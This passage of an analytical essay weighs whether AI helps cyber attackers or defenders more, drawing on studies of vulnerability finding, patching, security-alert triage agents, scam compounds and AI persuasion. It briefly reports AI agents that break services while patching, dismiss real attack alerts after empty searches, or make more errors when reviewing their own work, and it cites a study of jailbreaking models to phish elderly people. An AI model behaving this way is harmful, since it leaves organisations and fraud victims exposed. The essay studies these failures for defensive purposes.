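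Critics doubt even these modest numbers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that outsiders had to trust Anthropic about the rest. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, 15 more than in September. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and its criticism goes further than the evidence supports. Anthropic's overall count of fixes rose from 421 to 629 over the same two months, so the ledger is probably out of date. Garrity is right that the two counts don't agree, and Anthropic should explain why. On either count, fixes lag far behind findings.

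The lag fits the queueing model of Cosandal and colleagues, in which finding flaws faster stops helping a defender once the defender can't fix them as quickly. It also fits the argument about breadth, because one model could search more than a thousand projects from the same starting instructions, but each fix needed someone who knew that project.

### Can AI write the fixes as well?

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, scored teams on both finding and patching software flaws. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, the teams' systems had to do this in real C and Java projects with no human help. For the final, the organizers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the finalists' systems together found 54 and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch.

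That comes to 77% found and 61% patched. DARPA has also published higher figures of 86% and 68%, up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. The higher figures match the same 54 and 43 flaws divided by 63, the number of challenges reported in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. Whichever total is right, the systems patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found.

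They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java code and 6 in C. They produced 11 patches for these, all in Java. The lack of C patches may be chance with so few cases, but operating systems and browsers rely heavily on C and similar languages.

DARPA's figure of about $152 per successful task understates the cost per flaw. It counts every team's successes, even when several teams solved the same challenge, and it counts finding and patching a flaw as separate successes. The teams spent $359,000 in total and patched 54 different flaws, real and planted, which works out to about $6,600 per flaw. Companies pay people who report flaws rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and $6,600 is still a reasonable price for a fix in widely used software. Much of the money also went on duplicated effort that a single defender wouldn't need to pay for.

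The contest suggests that AI could write far more patches than maintainers now release, since even these older systems patched most of the flaws they found. But the contest's flaws were planted, so nobody had to persuade a volunteer to accept a patch or wait for a hospital to install it. DARPA later paid finalists to work with the maintainers of real software, and the finalists had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

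An AI's patch can also introduce a new flaw. The Hacker News cites research by the security company Veracode in which AI introduced a security risk in about 44% of coding tasks. A maintainer who accepts an AI's patch without reading it might fix one flaw and add another without noticing.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, measured another kind of harm, a patch that stops the service from working. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box's contest platform. In each match, two teams of AI agents received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to attack the other team's machine and one to defend its own, and every agent used Claude Sonnet 4. This gave 46 attempts each at attack and defense.

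| Result | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched and kept the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defense looks almost twice as successful as attack if any patch counts as a success. The difference is no longer statistically significant if the service also has to stay up, or under the strictest definition of success. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and lost points when something stopped working. Stolen files decided only three of the 11 matches that had a winner. In the other eight, the winner was the team that had kept its services running better.

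Balassone and colleagues describe the result as near-parity and as evidence against the view that AI inevitably favors attackers. But with 46 attempts, the study could easily have missed a real difference. If defense means patching a machine and keeping it running, the data are consistent with anything from a 14-percentage-point lead for defense to a 22-point lead for attack. The success rates also depend on what counts as defense. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, yet the strictest definition credits a defender for keeping attackers out only if it also patched something.

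The conditions were unusual too. Matches lasted 15 minutes, which cut off attacks that needed several stages. Defenders started with full control of their machines, while attackers knew only an address. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, the model is now old, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software the agents ran on. The drop from 54% to 24% is the result most likely to carry over to a hospital, because a team responsible for patient records can't accept a fix that takes the records offline. It has to test each update first, and the flaw stays open in the meantime.

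### Could defenders use up the flaws?

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more in the long run, though attackers may gain first if developers release models carelessly. They compare AI to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge amounts of random input and watch for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared, but they are now a routine part of protecting open-source software.

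The case for searching first is strongest if flaws can run out, as they do in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. The data-transfer program curl offers some evidence that they can. Its code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview flagged five problems. Only one proved to be a security flaw, of low severity. Epoch AI reports that curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found better or more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Anthropic later sent more reports. By November, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 and confirmed six, all of low severity, with nine still pending, according to VulnCheck.

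Another sign to look for is overlap between the flaws that different searchers find. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, if one side finds A of N flaws at random and the other finds D, they will share about A × D/N. If two searches each find 100 flaws and share 50, the estimated total is therefore about 200. If they share only one, it is about 10,000. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same easy flaws, as searches with similar models probably do.

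VulnCheck reports that Anthropic's ledger listed 2 duplicates in September and 1,670 in November, or 23% of its entries. Garrity thinks other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, there may be fewer flaws left to find, but those that remain are less likely to stay secret, because attackers could be finding them too. However, Anthropic's own models may have found some of the flaws twice, so we can't use the duplicates to work out how many flaws there are.

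Other evidence suggests that more flaws remain to be found than it seems. A program that one model has searched thoroughly may still contain flaws that only a better model can find. Mozilla found ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as an earlier search had found with Opus 4.6. In OpenBSD, 27 years of careful human review had also missed flaws. Curl suggests that better models will eventually stop finding many new flaws, but most software has been examined far less thoroughly than curl.

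Attackers can also use a flaw until it is fixed, even if defenders have already found it. Suppose open-source software contained 100,000 flaws and an attacker found 1,000 of them at random. If maintainers had fixed all 37,966 of the possible flaws Anthropic found, the attacker would have about 620 left. Since they are known to have fixed only 629, the attacker would have about 994. By this measure, fixes from the largest search for flaws ever made public have so far removed less than 1% of the attacker's options. In practice, defenders do better because they fix the most serious flaws in the most widely used software first.

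Meanwhile, programmers keep adding new flaws, and AI now writes a great deal of code. Anthropic argues that developers will use the same models to catch mistakes before release. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. TNW (2026) reports that the grants will pay for patching, for automated tools that other projects can copy, and for designs that close off whole classes of attack. Those designs could matter most over time, because nobody has to find the flaws they prevent or install fixes for them.

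Searching for flaws before attackers do also helps only the software that defenders examine. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that attackers used to favor widely used programs because exploits were expensive to develop and one exploit could reach many victims. If AI makes exploits cheap, obscure and neglected software becomes worth attacking too. Glasswing sensibly concentrates on software that many people depend on, but this leaves out programs such as an old scheduling program that only forty hospitals use and whose maker may no longer have anyone able to fix it.

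### When a fix shows attackers where to look

A published fix protects people who install it but exposes those who don't, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn flaws that were public, but not yet widely patched, into working exploits. This is easier than discovering a flaw because the attacker already knows the flaw exists and roughly where it is. By convention, the industry waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, but the delay helps less if a model can work them out from the patch.

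The outcome then depends on whether defenders can install a patch before attackers turn it into an exploit. Suppose an attacker used to need 30 days to do that, and a hospital needs 20 days to test and install the patch. The hospital is safe with 10 days to spare, and it is still safe if AI halves both times. But if AI cuts the attacker's time to one day and the hospital still takes 20, the hospital is exposed for 19 days after every important patch. Few organizations can install patches within a day, since most businesses in the British survey mentioned earlier had no policy of installing updates even within two weeks.

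So far, attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws that Glasswing exposed. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 publicly recorded flaws and knows of only two that anyone has exploited, one in the publishing program Ghost and one in a file server made by Rejetto. This counts against the most alarming predictions. However, the count would not include flaws that criminals discovered with their own AI, and victims don't always learn how an intruder got in. Many of the records are also only a few months old. The count doesn't show how long attackers took to exploit a flaw after disclosure, so we can't use it to judge whether AI is shortening that time.

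The evidence so far suggests that AI most helps whoever controls the most steps. Mozilla can search Firefox for flaws, fix them and send users the update. AI can speed up all of these steps, and attackers can no longer exploit the flaws Mozilla removes. A hospital controls only the last step and waits for dozens of suppliers to do the first four. The better they do them, the more updates it receives. By May, Anthropic had reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its own patch counts to keep growing.

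For now, AI-driven searching probably makes well-run software companies safer and makes defense harder for organizations that are slow to update. Those organizations could benefit overall later if fixing catches up with finding, updates install automatically and safely, and new code contains fewer flaws, but none of these has happened on a large scale yet. Both Anthropic and UK AISI recommend measures that still work when a patch is late, such as stricter access controls, safer settings and thorough logs. Logs are useful only if someone reads them, and at a rural hospital that work falls to the same two people who install the updates.

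## Does AI help security teams cover more ground?

Organizations that can afford it have a security operations center, a team that reads logs to watch for intruders. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) describes how one works. Computers on the network record logins, downloads and connections. Software collects these records and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. Analysts close the harmless alerts and investigate the rest. If they find an intruder, they may disable an account, disconnect a machine or delete malicious files. Many teams can't keep up. Bono and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Vectra AI that as many as 67% of incidents go unresolved.

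A serious incident can require many specialties. After the Ascension attack, someone had to work out what the downloaded file did to the laptop, how the hackers moved through the network, how they got into the privileged account, which servers they controlled and what patient data they took. That required knowledge of malware, networks, user accounts, Windows servers and databases. Restoring thousands of computers and notifying millions of patients required other skills.

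An AI assistant could help a security team get through the same alerts faster, or it could let the team cover alerts and systems that nobody checked before. Only the added coverage supports the argument that AI favors breadth, because a team that works faster but leaves the same gaps unchecked is just as open to attack through them.

### Faster at the same work

Microsoft has run several studies of Security Copilot, an AI assistant it sells. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) tested 181 freelance IT administrators on problems with sign-ins and company devices. Half of them, chosen at random, could use Copilot. Those with Copilot scored 6.97 points out of 11, compared with 5.18 for the others, and took about 30% less time for comparable accuracy. On open questions, they reported about two and a half times as many relevant facts, although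 an AI model graded the answers and may have favored those written with another AI's help. On multiple-choice questions, the overall gain was small and could have been due to chance.

Less experienced administrators seemed to gain more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In an earlier trial of the same product, cited by Bono and Xu, the quality of novices' work on investigating security incidents rose by 35% and that of professionals by 7%. This is encouraging for the hospital's two staff, who are probably novices in most of the fields they cover.

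The gains also appear in live operations, though the evidence is weaker. Bono and colleagues compared 89 organizations that adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that didn't, using records of 95,522 incidents. From the third month, adopters resolved incidents about 30% faster than the comparison group. There was no clear difference in the first two months, and the later result only just reached statistical significance. Adopters may have hired more analysts at the same time. More importantly, the study measured time from when an analyst opened an incident, so it can't show whether anyone got to the incidents that used to go unopened.

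Researchers with no product to sell found similar savings at a university's security operations center. Two of them worked there as analysts for 14 months and built an AI assistant for the job (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026, *It is Not Yet Another Tool*). Six other analysts then used it on 108 alerts. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time, but the estimate relies on the analysts' own reports of how long the work used to take.

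The analysts reused some or all of the assistant's text in 91% of their final reports but kept its verdict in only 67%, often because they could settle cases it had marked "uncertain". They closed 26 of those 40 cases as harmless. Of those 26, 15 involved the same kind of private connection, which looks suspicious but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but it wasn't recorded in any system the assistant could search. Long-serving hospital staff also have this kind of local knowledge, so they may complement an AI model that knows more about security in general.

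### A thousand false alarms a day

A 30% time saving may do little for a team that is far behind. Suppose an organization's computers record 100,000 events a day, ten of them malicious. Its detection software flags 90% of the malicious events and 1% of the harmless ones. That produces 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, because harmless events far outnumber malicious ones.

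Suppose also that two analysts need 15 minutes for each alert and do nothing else for eight hours. They can investigate 64 alerts a day. If they pick alerts at random, they reach an average of 0.6 of a real alert a day, out of 9. An assistant that cuts their time per alert by 30% lets them investigate 91 alerts and raises that average to 0.8. Raising the software's detection rate from 90% to 99% would add only about one real alert to those awaiting investigation.

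They would gain much more from an AI that closed most of the false alerts before anyone saw them.

| Situation | False alerts left for people | Real alerts left for people | Real alerts people reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 9 | 0.6 |
| Assistant cuts time per alert by 30% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.8 |
| AI closes 98% of false alerts and 5% of real ones | 20 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| AI closes 98% of false alerts and 40% of real ones | 20 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

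The AI has to be very good at recognizing harmless events. It would have to close 99.1% of the false alerts, without closing any real ones, for half of the remaining alerts to be real.

Even the bad filter in the last row, which throws away 40% of the real alerts, finds nine times as many attacks as two overwhelmed people. But it would harm a bank with enough staff to investigate all 1,009 alerts, which would otherwise have seen all nine real ones. So this kind of AI helps most where the gaps in coverage are largest, as the argument from breadth predicts. The example exaggerates the benefit because real analysts start with the alerts that look most serious instead of picking at random. Attackers may also learn what the filter ignores and limit themselves to that.

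### Can AI safely close an alert?

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded network activity, 225 of them related to an attack. For each alert, the agent could search the surrounding records before deciding whether to dismiss it or pass it to a person. The researchers tried five common ways of organizing the agent's work, and each dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts. Having the agent review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79.

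They then built a system that divides the work among three agents. One gathers evidence and proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. It missed only 3.1% of attack alerts and, judging by its scores, sent analysts just 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. At those rates, the analysts in the example would receive about 12 false alerts and nearly 9 real ones a day.

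That is probably too optimistic. In this sample, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that never flagged anything harmless. Passing on only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, while the new system missed seven. Nobody could have known this beforehand, but it means the test had few cases in which the same rule flagged both attacks and ordinary activity. The comparison between designs is more informative, since they were all tested on the same alerts. They also all used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and current models might miss fewer attacks even with a simple design.

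In one of the failures, four of the five common designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts when the agent's searches returned no records. An empty search can mean that nothing happened or that the activity wasn't recorded. An AI that doesn't distinguish between the two will close alerts most readily in areas where the team keeps no records.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft study of a Microsoft product, 167 security analysts judged emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Analysts who had the agent's help found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, mostly because they skipped emails the agent had judged harmless. That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes. It falls to about 5 times with an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails and is right about 80% of the emails it flags, which is close to Microsoft's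 own measurements. People asked to check the AI's decisions may not catch many of its mistakes.

The agent had made no mistakes on the emails in the trial, so Bono changed some of its verdicts to wrong ones. Analysts who saw a malicious email labeled harmless missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. Bono concludes that people should skip the emails the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it anyway. That saves a lot of time, but nobody catches the attacks the agent clears by mistake.

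*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 security staff. They said that as they delegated more work to AI, they worried less about false alarms and more about missing attacks because they relied on it too much.

### Joining evidence from separate systems

Lohn counts defenders' ability to watch their own networks among their advantages. AI can strengthen this advantage by combining data from separate systems. At the university that Banstola and colleagues studied, an analyst investigating a typical alert had to check the reputation of an outside address, search the logs for the internal computer that had contacted it, look up which device had been using that computer's network address at the time, and then find the device's owner. Each system had its own login and way of writing queries, and "the analyst was the integration layer". The AI assistant ran these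 searches itself, using each result to decide what to look up next.

This comes closer to supporting the argument from breadth, because the assistant replaces a person's knowledge of several different systems. A small organization could also run it. The assistant ran on a single machine inside the center, using models that anyone can download, so no sensitive records left the network, which would matter to a hospital that holds patient data. The assistant could only read records, so a mistaken search could waste time but not shut down a server.

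Combining evidence from different systems can also greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose each of the 100,000 events in the earlier example leaves traces in two systems, such as login records and network traffic. Each system flags 90% of malicious events and 1% of harmless ones, independently of the other. If the team investigates only events that both systems flag, it gets 10 false alerts a day instead of 1,000, and about 8 true ones instead of 9. The actual improvement would be smaller because real systems aren't independent. For example, a doctor who logs in from a hotel abroad may look suspicious in both.

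### Systems that nobody watches

Some attackers avoid the systems that keep useful records. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, describes intruders who hide in routers and other devices at the edge of a network, which often can't run ordinary detection software. Others hide in hypervisors, software that lets one physical machine run many virtual ones. An intruder there can copy a server's disk without logging in to the server.

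A hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed in place for an average of 393 days. Organizations commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so when they discover such an intruder, they may have no record of how it got in. Kutscher (2026) adds in *M-Trends 2026* that many edge devices have little storage and can't support the usual security tools, which leaves investigators with little to examine.

An AI that reads alerts can't help with a device that produces none. Mandiant recommends sending records from these devices and from hypervisors to a central store and keeping them for longer. An AI model could tell a small team how to set this up, and could then read records that the team would never have time for. That would increase the team's coverage, which matters a great deal under the weakest-link rule. The trials described here show that AI helps people handle the alerts they already have. But none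 of them counted how many systems a team watched before and after it got AI, so the more important claim, that AI lets a team cover more systems, is untested.

### Where defenders use AI

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) reviewed research and real-world reports on each stage of defense in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*. They found that defenders used AI mainly to test systems for weaknesses and to detect attacks. They found mostly research papers on using AI to analyze flaws and trace their causes, which they call triage. They found no work on using AI to install fixes, which takes hospitals 471 days on average. They separately discuss another kind of triage, sorting alerts, as one of the jobs in which AI already makes security teams more productive.

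Guo and colleagues expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because attackers can better tolerate its mistakes. When AI makes a mistake, defenders may miss an intruder or block a system that people need.

More recent surveys suggest that AI use in response has caught up with detection, while its use in finding and fixing weaknesses still lags behind. IBM, which sells security products, sponsors a yearly study of organizations that have suffered a breach. Security Management's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* (2025) reports that 30% of them used AI extensively for prevention in 2025, 29% for detection, 26% for investigation and 27% for response. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that half of the organizations had AI agents for threat hunting, response and containment, but only 18% had them for finding and managing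 vulnerabilities. The two surveys used different questions, so they can't show how fast use has grown.

Of the uses of AI in this list, threat hunting comes closest to covering new ground, because it means searching for intruders that no alert has revealed. But IBM combines it with response and containment, so some of that half may use AI only on alerts they already had.

### Are defenders getting faster?

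If AI were greatly improving coverage, organizations should be finding intruders sooner. The average time to identify and contain a breach fell to 241 days in IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), the lowest in nine years. But it rose to 247 days in SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), with 183 days to identify the breach and 64 to contain it. Mandiant, which investigates targeted attacks, also found that intruders were going unnoticed for slightly longer.

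| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| IBM: average time to identify and contain a breach | 241 days (2025 report) | 247 days (2026 report) |
| Mandiant: median time before anyone notices an intruder | 11 days (2024) | 14 days (2025) |
| Mandiant: share of intrusions the victim detected first | 43% (2024) | 52% (2025) |

IBM's times are much longer because they include the time to contain the breach, are averages, which a few very long cases can raise, and come from different organizations.

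Organizations that use AI respond faster than those that don't. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* reports a difference of 80 days in IBM's 2025 study, and the blog Alston Privacy reports about 65 days in the 2026 study. These are correlations, and organizations that can afford a lot of security AI can probably afford more analysts too, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from AI.

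The slightly longer times don't show that AI has failed, either. Mandiant attributes the increase in its figure largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers, and the median intruder in those cases went unnoticed for 122 days. More such cases would raise the overall figure even if defenders had improved at everything else. The share of intrusions that victims detected first rose from 43% to 52%, which is better evidence of wider coverage, though the rise could have causes other than AI. All these figures are also old by AI standards. Mandiant's cover 2025, and IBM's latest cover breaches up to February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

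Responding quickly has also become more important. Some criminals specialize in breaking in and pass the access to another group, which may then install ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It attributes the change to criminals working together directly instead of selling access on underground markets, not to AI. The faster hand-off leaves security teams much less time to deal with an alert that looks minor. A hospital with two security staff usually has nobody watching at night, so an AI agent that could investigate an alert at 3 a.m. would cover more hours, even if it watched no new systems. To stop the attack before morning, the hospital would have to let the agent disconnect machines without asking staff first.

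## Does AI favor fraudsters or those who stop them?

Many frauds don't require breaching a bank's computer security, because the customer sends the money willingly. British banks call these authorized frauds, or scams. In unauthorized frauds, a thief uses someone's card or account without permission. Like an intrusion, a scam is a chain of steps. The criminal chooses a target, makes contact, wins the target's trust, takes the money and moves it out of reach.

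### Inside a scam company

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with scam compounds in Southeast Asia for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Most were low-level workers, and many of those were survivors of trafficking. The compounds practice romance-baiting, in which a scammer spends weeks becoming a victim's friend or lover, then steers the victim toward a fake cryptocurrency investment. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff contacted victims and won their trust, then had to hand them over to senior specialists, who took the money.

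Such a company can buy much of what it needs. Workers registered social media profiles with purchased identities, and one survivor had heard that a copy of an investment website cost a little over $200. CGAP's *Solutions to Protect Consumers from Fraud in Digital Finance*, a working paper from a group that promotes access to financial services, describes online markets for stolen personal data, invented identities and mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money.

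| Step | What criminals can get without AI | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Stolen personal data | Automatic research on each person |
| Make contact | Identities for fake profiles, at $70 to $100 | Varied opening messages in many languages |
| Win trust | Scripts and forced labor | Fluent replies and face-swapped video calls |
| Take the money | Ready-made investment websites | Little so far |
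| Move the money | Mule accounts | Fake faces and documents for opening accounts |

AI's breadth probably gives fraudsters fewer new abilities than it gives amateur hackers, because fraudsters could already pay for the specialist skills they lacked. AI helps them mostly when it costs less than the people they could hire or coerce. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labor still cost less than AI, and that this was the main barrier to full automation.

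AI is nevertheless part of the daily work. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward reported using ChatGPT. Workers routinely used it to polish their writing, translate messages and draft replies from a victim's chat history. Less often, they used it to write opening messages or to help one worker run several chats at once, and nobody reported an AI that ran a whole scam. Translation is the clearest case of AI widening a worker's skills. Workers no longer need to share a language with the victim because AI lets them write fluently in Arabic, Spanish or Italian, so the company can target victims in many more countries.

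The steps that involve money have changed less, and insiders consistently called them too critical to automate. In a company of 300, about 261 people hold the conversations and 39 do everything else. If AI let each of the 261 win over twice as many victims, the 39 would have twice as many people to defraud and twice as much money to launder. The company could instead save money by halving its conversation staff and keeping the number of victims the same.

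AI can help criminals open mule accounts by faking the face or identity that a bank checks. But criminals have to keep replacing these accounts as banks freeze them, whereas they can reuse a convincing persona indefinitely.

### How well does AI persuade?

Early AI models wrote mediocre phishing emails. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), between 30 and 44% of recipients clicked on links in GPT-4's emails, compared with 69 to 79% for emails that followed a method designed by people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested a tool that researched each target and wrote the email without human help. 54% of recipients clicked, the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for generic phishing emails. Human help raised the AI's rate only to 56%. With 101 people in four groups, one more click would move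 a group's rate by about four percentage points, so the sample is too small to establish that AI and the experts were exactly equal, but AI clearly did much better than generic phishing.

Success rates depend heavily on who receives the emails and what the emails say. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports that only 12 of 268 AI-written emails to older people succeeded. Someone who clicks may still not lose money. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

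Gressel and colleagues tested the slower work of winning trust. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, not knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%), while the human partners persuaded four (18%). Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI. However, the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers, and they recommended a different app from the AI's.

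The evidence on ordinary persuasion is much stronger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In text chats about British policy, AI moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did and 8.2 points further than ordinary people did. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers by about 7.

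Much of AI's advantage came from how fast and how much it wrote. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it still had about twice the effect of ordinary people but only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A scammer who poses as a lover has to keep roughly to human speed and length. Gressel and colleagues' AI sent short messages with delays and typing mistakes so that it would pass for a person. Even with that limit, a criminal could run many copies of an AI at once, and a fake investment adviser or customer service chatbot could use AI's full speed.

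Two other findings should worry people trying to stop fraud. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. The effects faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a scammer only needs the victim to believe the story until the payment goes through.

These experiments tested giving pennies to a famous charity, which is very different from sending one's savings to a stranger. Their results also don't inherently favor fraudsters over those who stop them. British banks have specialist staff who talk to customers about risky payments, a practice the banks call "breaking the spell". An AI that can talk someone into a donation might also talk someone out of a payment, though Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test that.

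### Why rising losses don't prove that AI is to blame

Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, in 3 million reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). The FBI counted almost $21 billion in losses from online crime, some of which may also be in the FTC's total. Many victims never report their losses, and the FTC estimates that the full cost for 2024 could be as high as $195.9 billion, according to the Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

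The FBI also counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 22,364 of them, with losses of nearly $893 million, or about 4% of total losses. The FBI warned that these figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims can rarely tell whether an AI wrote the messages they received. But some complaints may mention AI only because the scammer was selling a fake AI investment, so the figures could also be too high.

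Fraud losses reported to the FTC have risen every year for the last six years and by nearly 430% since 2020, according to testimony quoted by The Daily Hodl (2026), so the rise began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The FTC attributes the rise largely to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. AI could have contributed to these large losses, but so could the other causes CGAP lists, including social media, faster payments and the growth of organized crime.

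British figures show even more clearly how little the total reveals. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banking industry's trade body, gives these losses:

| UK losses | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized fraud | £583m | £484m | £576m |
| Unauthorized fraud | £730m | £744m | £703m |
| Total | £1,314m | £1,228m | £1,280m |

British losses to scams were slightly higher in 2021 than in the last column, even before adjusting for inflation. The 19% rise between the last two columns is therefore not enough to show that AI increased scams.

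AI alone doesn't explain the mix of scams either. Cloned voices should make it easier to impersonate a bank or the police, but British losses to that kind of scam fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since comparable records began in 2020. In the United States, the FTC reports that losses to impostors of all kinds reached $3.5 billion, nearly three times the 2020 figure. Criminals in both countries can use the same AI, so other differences, such as how banks check payments, probably matter a lot.

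British losses to investment and romance scams reached record highs, and these scams depend on long conversations, which require less labor with AI. But victims can take years to realize they have been scammed, and UK Finance counts a scam only once a bank has confirmed it. Many of the cases in the 2025 figures began before that year.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's payments regulator commissioned, found that scam losses through the main bank transfer system were about 21% lower in the year from October 2024 than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. It counted scams by the date they happened and, to make the two periods comparable, included only those that victims reported within six months. UK Finance objects that this misses slow scams, and says romance scam victims make an average of 9.7 payments before they realize they are being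 scammed. Losses from quick scams therefore probably fell, but it's too early to know about slow scams, where AI may help criminals most.

### Who can see the whole scam?

Banks' best results come from specialized AI. CGAP describes models that compare how a customer types, swipes and spends with that customer's usual behavior and flag anything odd within milliseconds. British banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorized fraud in 2025, or 70 pence of every pound that thieves tried to take. Detection software contributed to this, as did passcodes and other checks. But a model built to judge payments can't assess a love letter or an investment website, so its success is not evidence that general-purpose AI helps defenders cover many fields.

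These models are also worse at detecting scams than account takeovers. A thief who takes over an account tends to behave differently from its owner, but in a scam the real owner logs in, types as usual and wants to pay. Criminals may be moving toward scams because banks find them harder to detect. In Ireland, scams grew from 35% of payment fraud by value in 2024 to more than 45%, according to The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*.

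General-purpose AI can read the messages themselves. In the 2024 phishing study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized well over 90% of phishing emails, including several that people had thought harmless, with few false alarms. But when Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular safety filters, the filters flagged none of them. Such filters look for things like threats and hate speech, which don't appear when a scammer asks about someone's day. A general-purpose model might do better if asked directly whether the conversation looked like a scam.

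Someone has to show an AI the conversation before it can detect the scam, and each defender has only part of the evidence. A dating site has the fake profile and the opening messages, but scammers soon move the victim to an encrypted app. A phone company can see who called whom. The victim's bank sees the money leave, another bank sees it arrive, and the police may hear about it months later. An AI developer may have the scammer's drafts. OpenAI and Anthropic say they act against such abuse, but neither sees the payment. The only person who sees most of the scam is the victim, who trusts the scammer.

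The university's AI assistant in the previous section could combine records because they all belonged to one organization. Fraud data is spread across companies, and the obstacle to combining it is permission and incentive more than skill. AI could help read the data once it is shared, but it can't make companies share it. Payment firms told Frontier Economics that sharing data is worthwhile only once most firms take part, that it costs small firms more relative to the benefit, and that efforts to make it compulsory had stalled. When UK Finance shared intelligence with one large online platform in a trial, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent advertisements.

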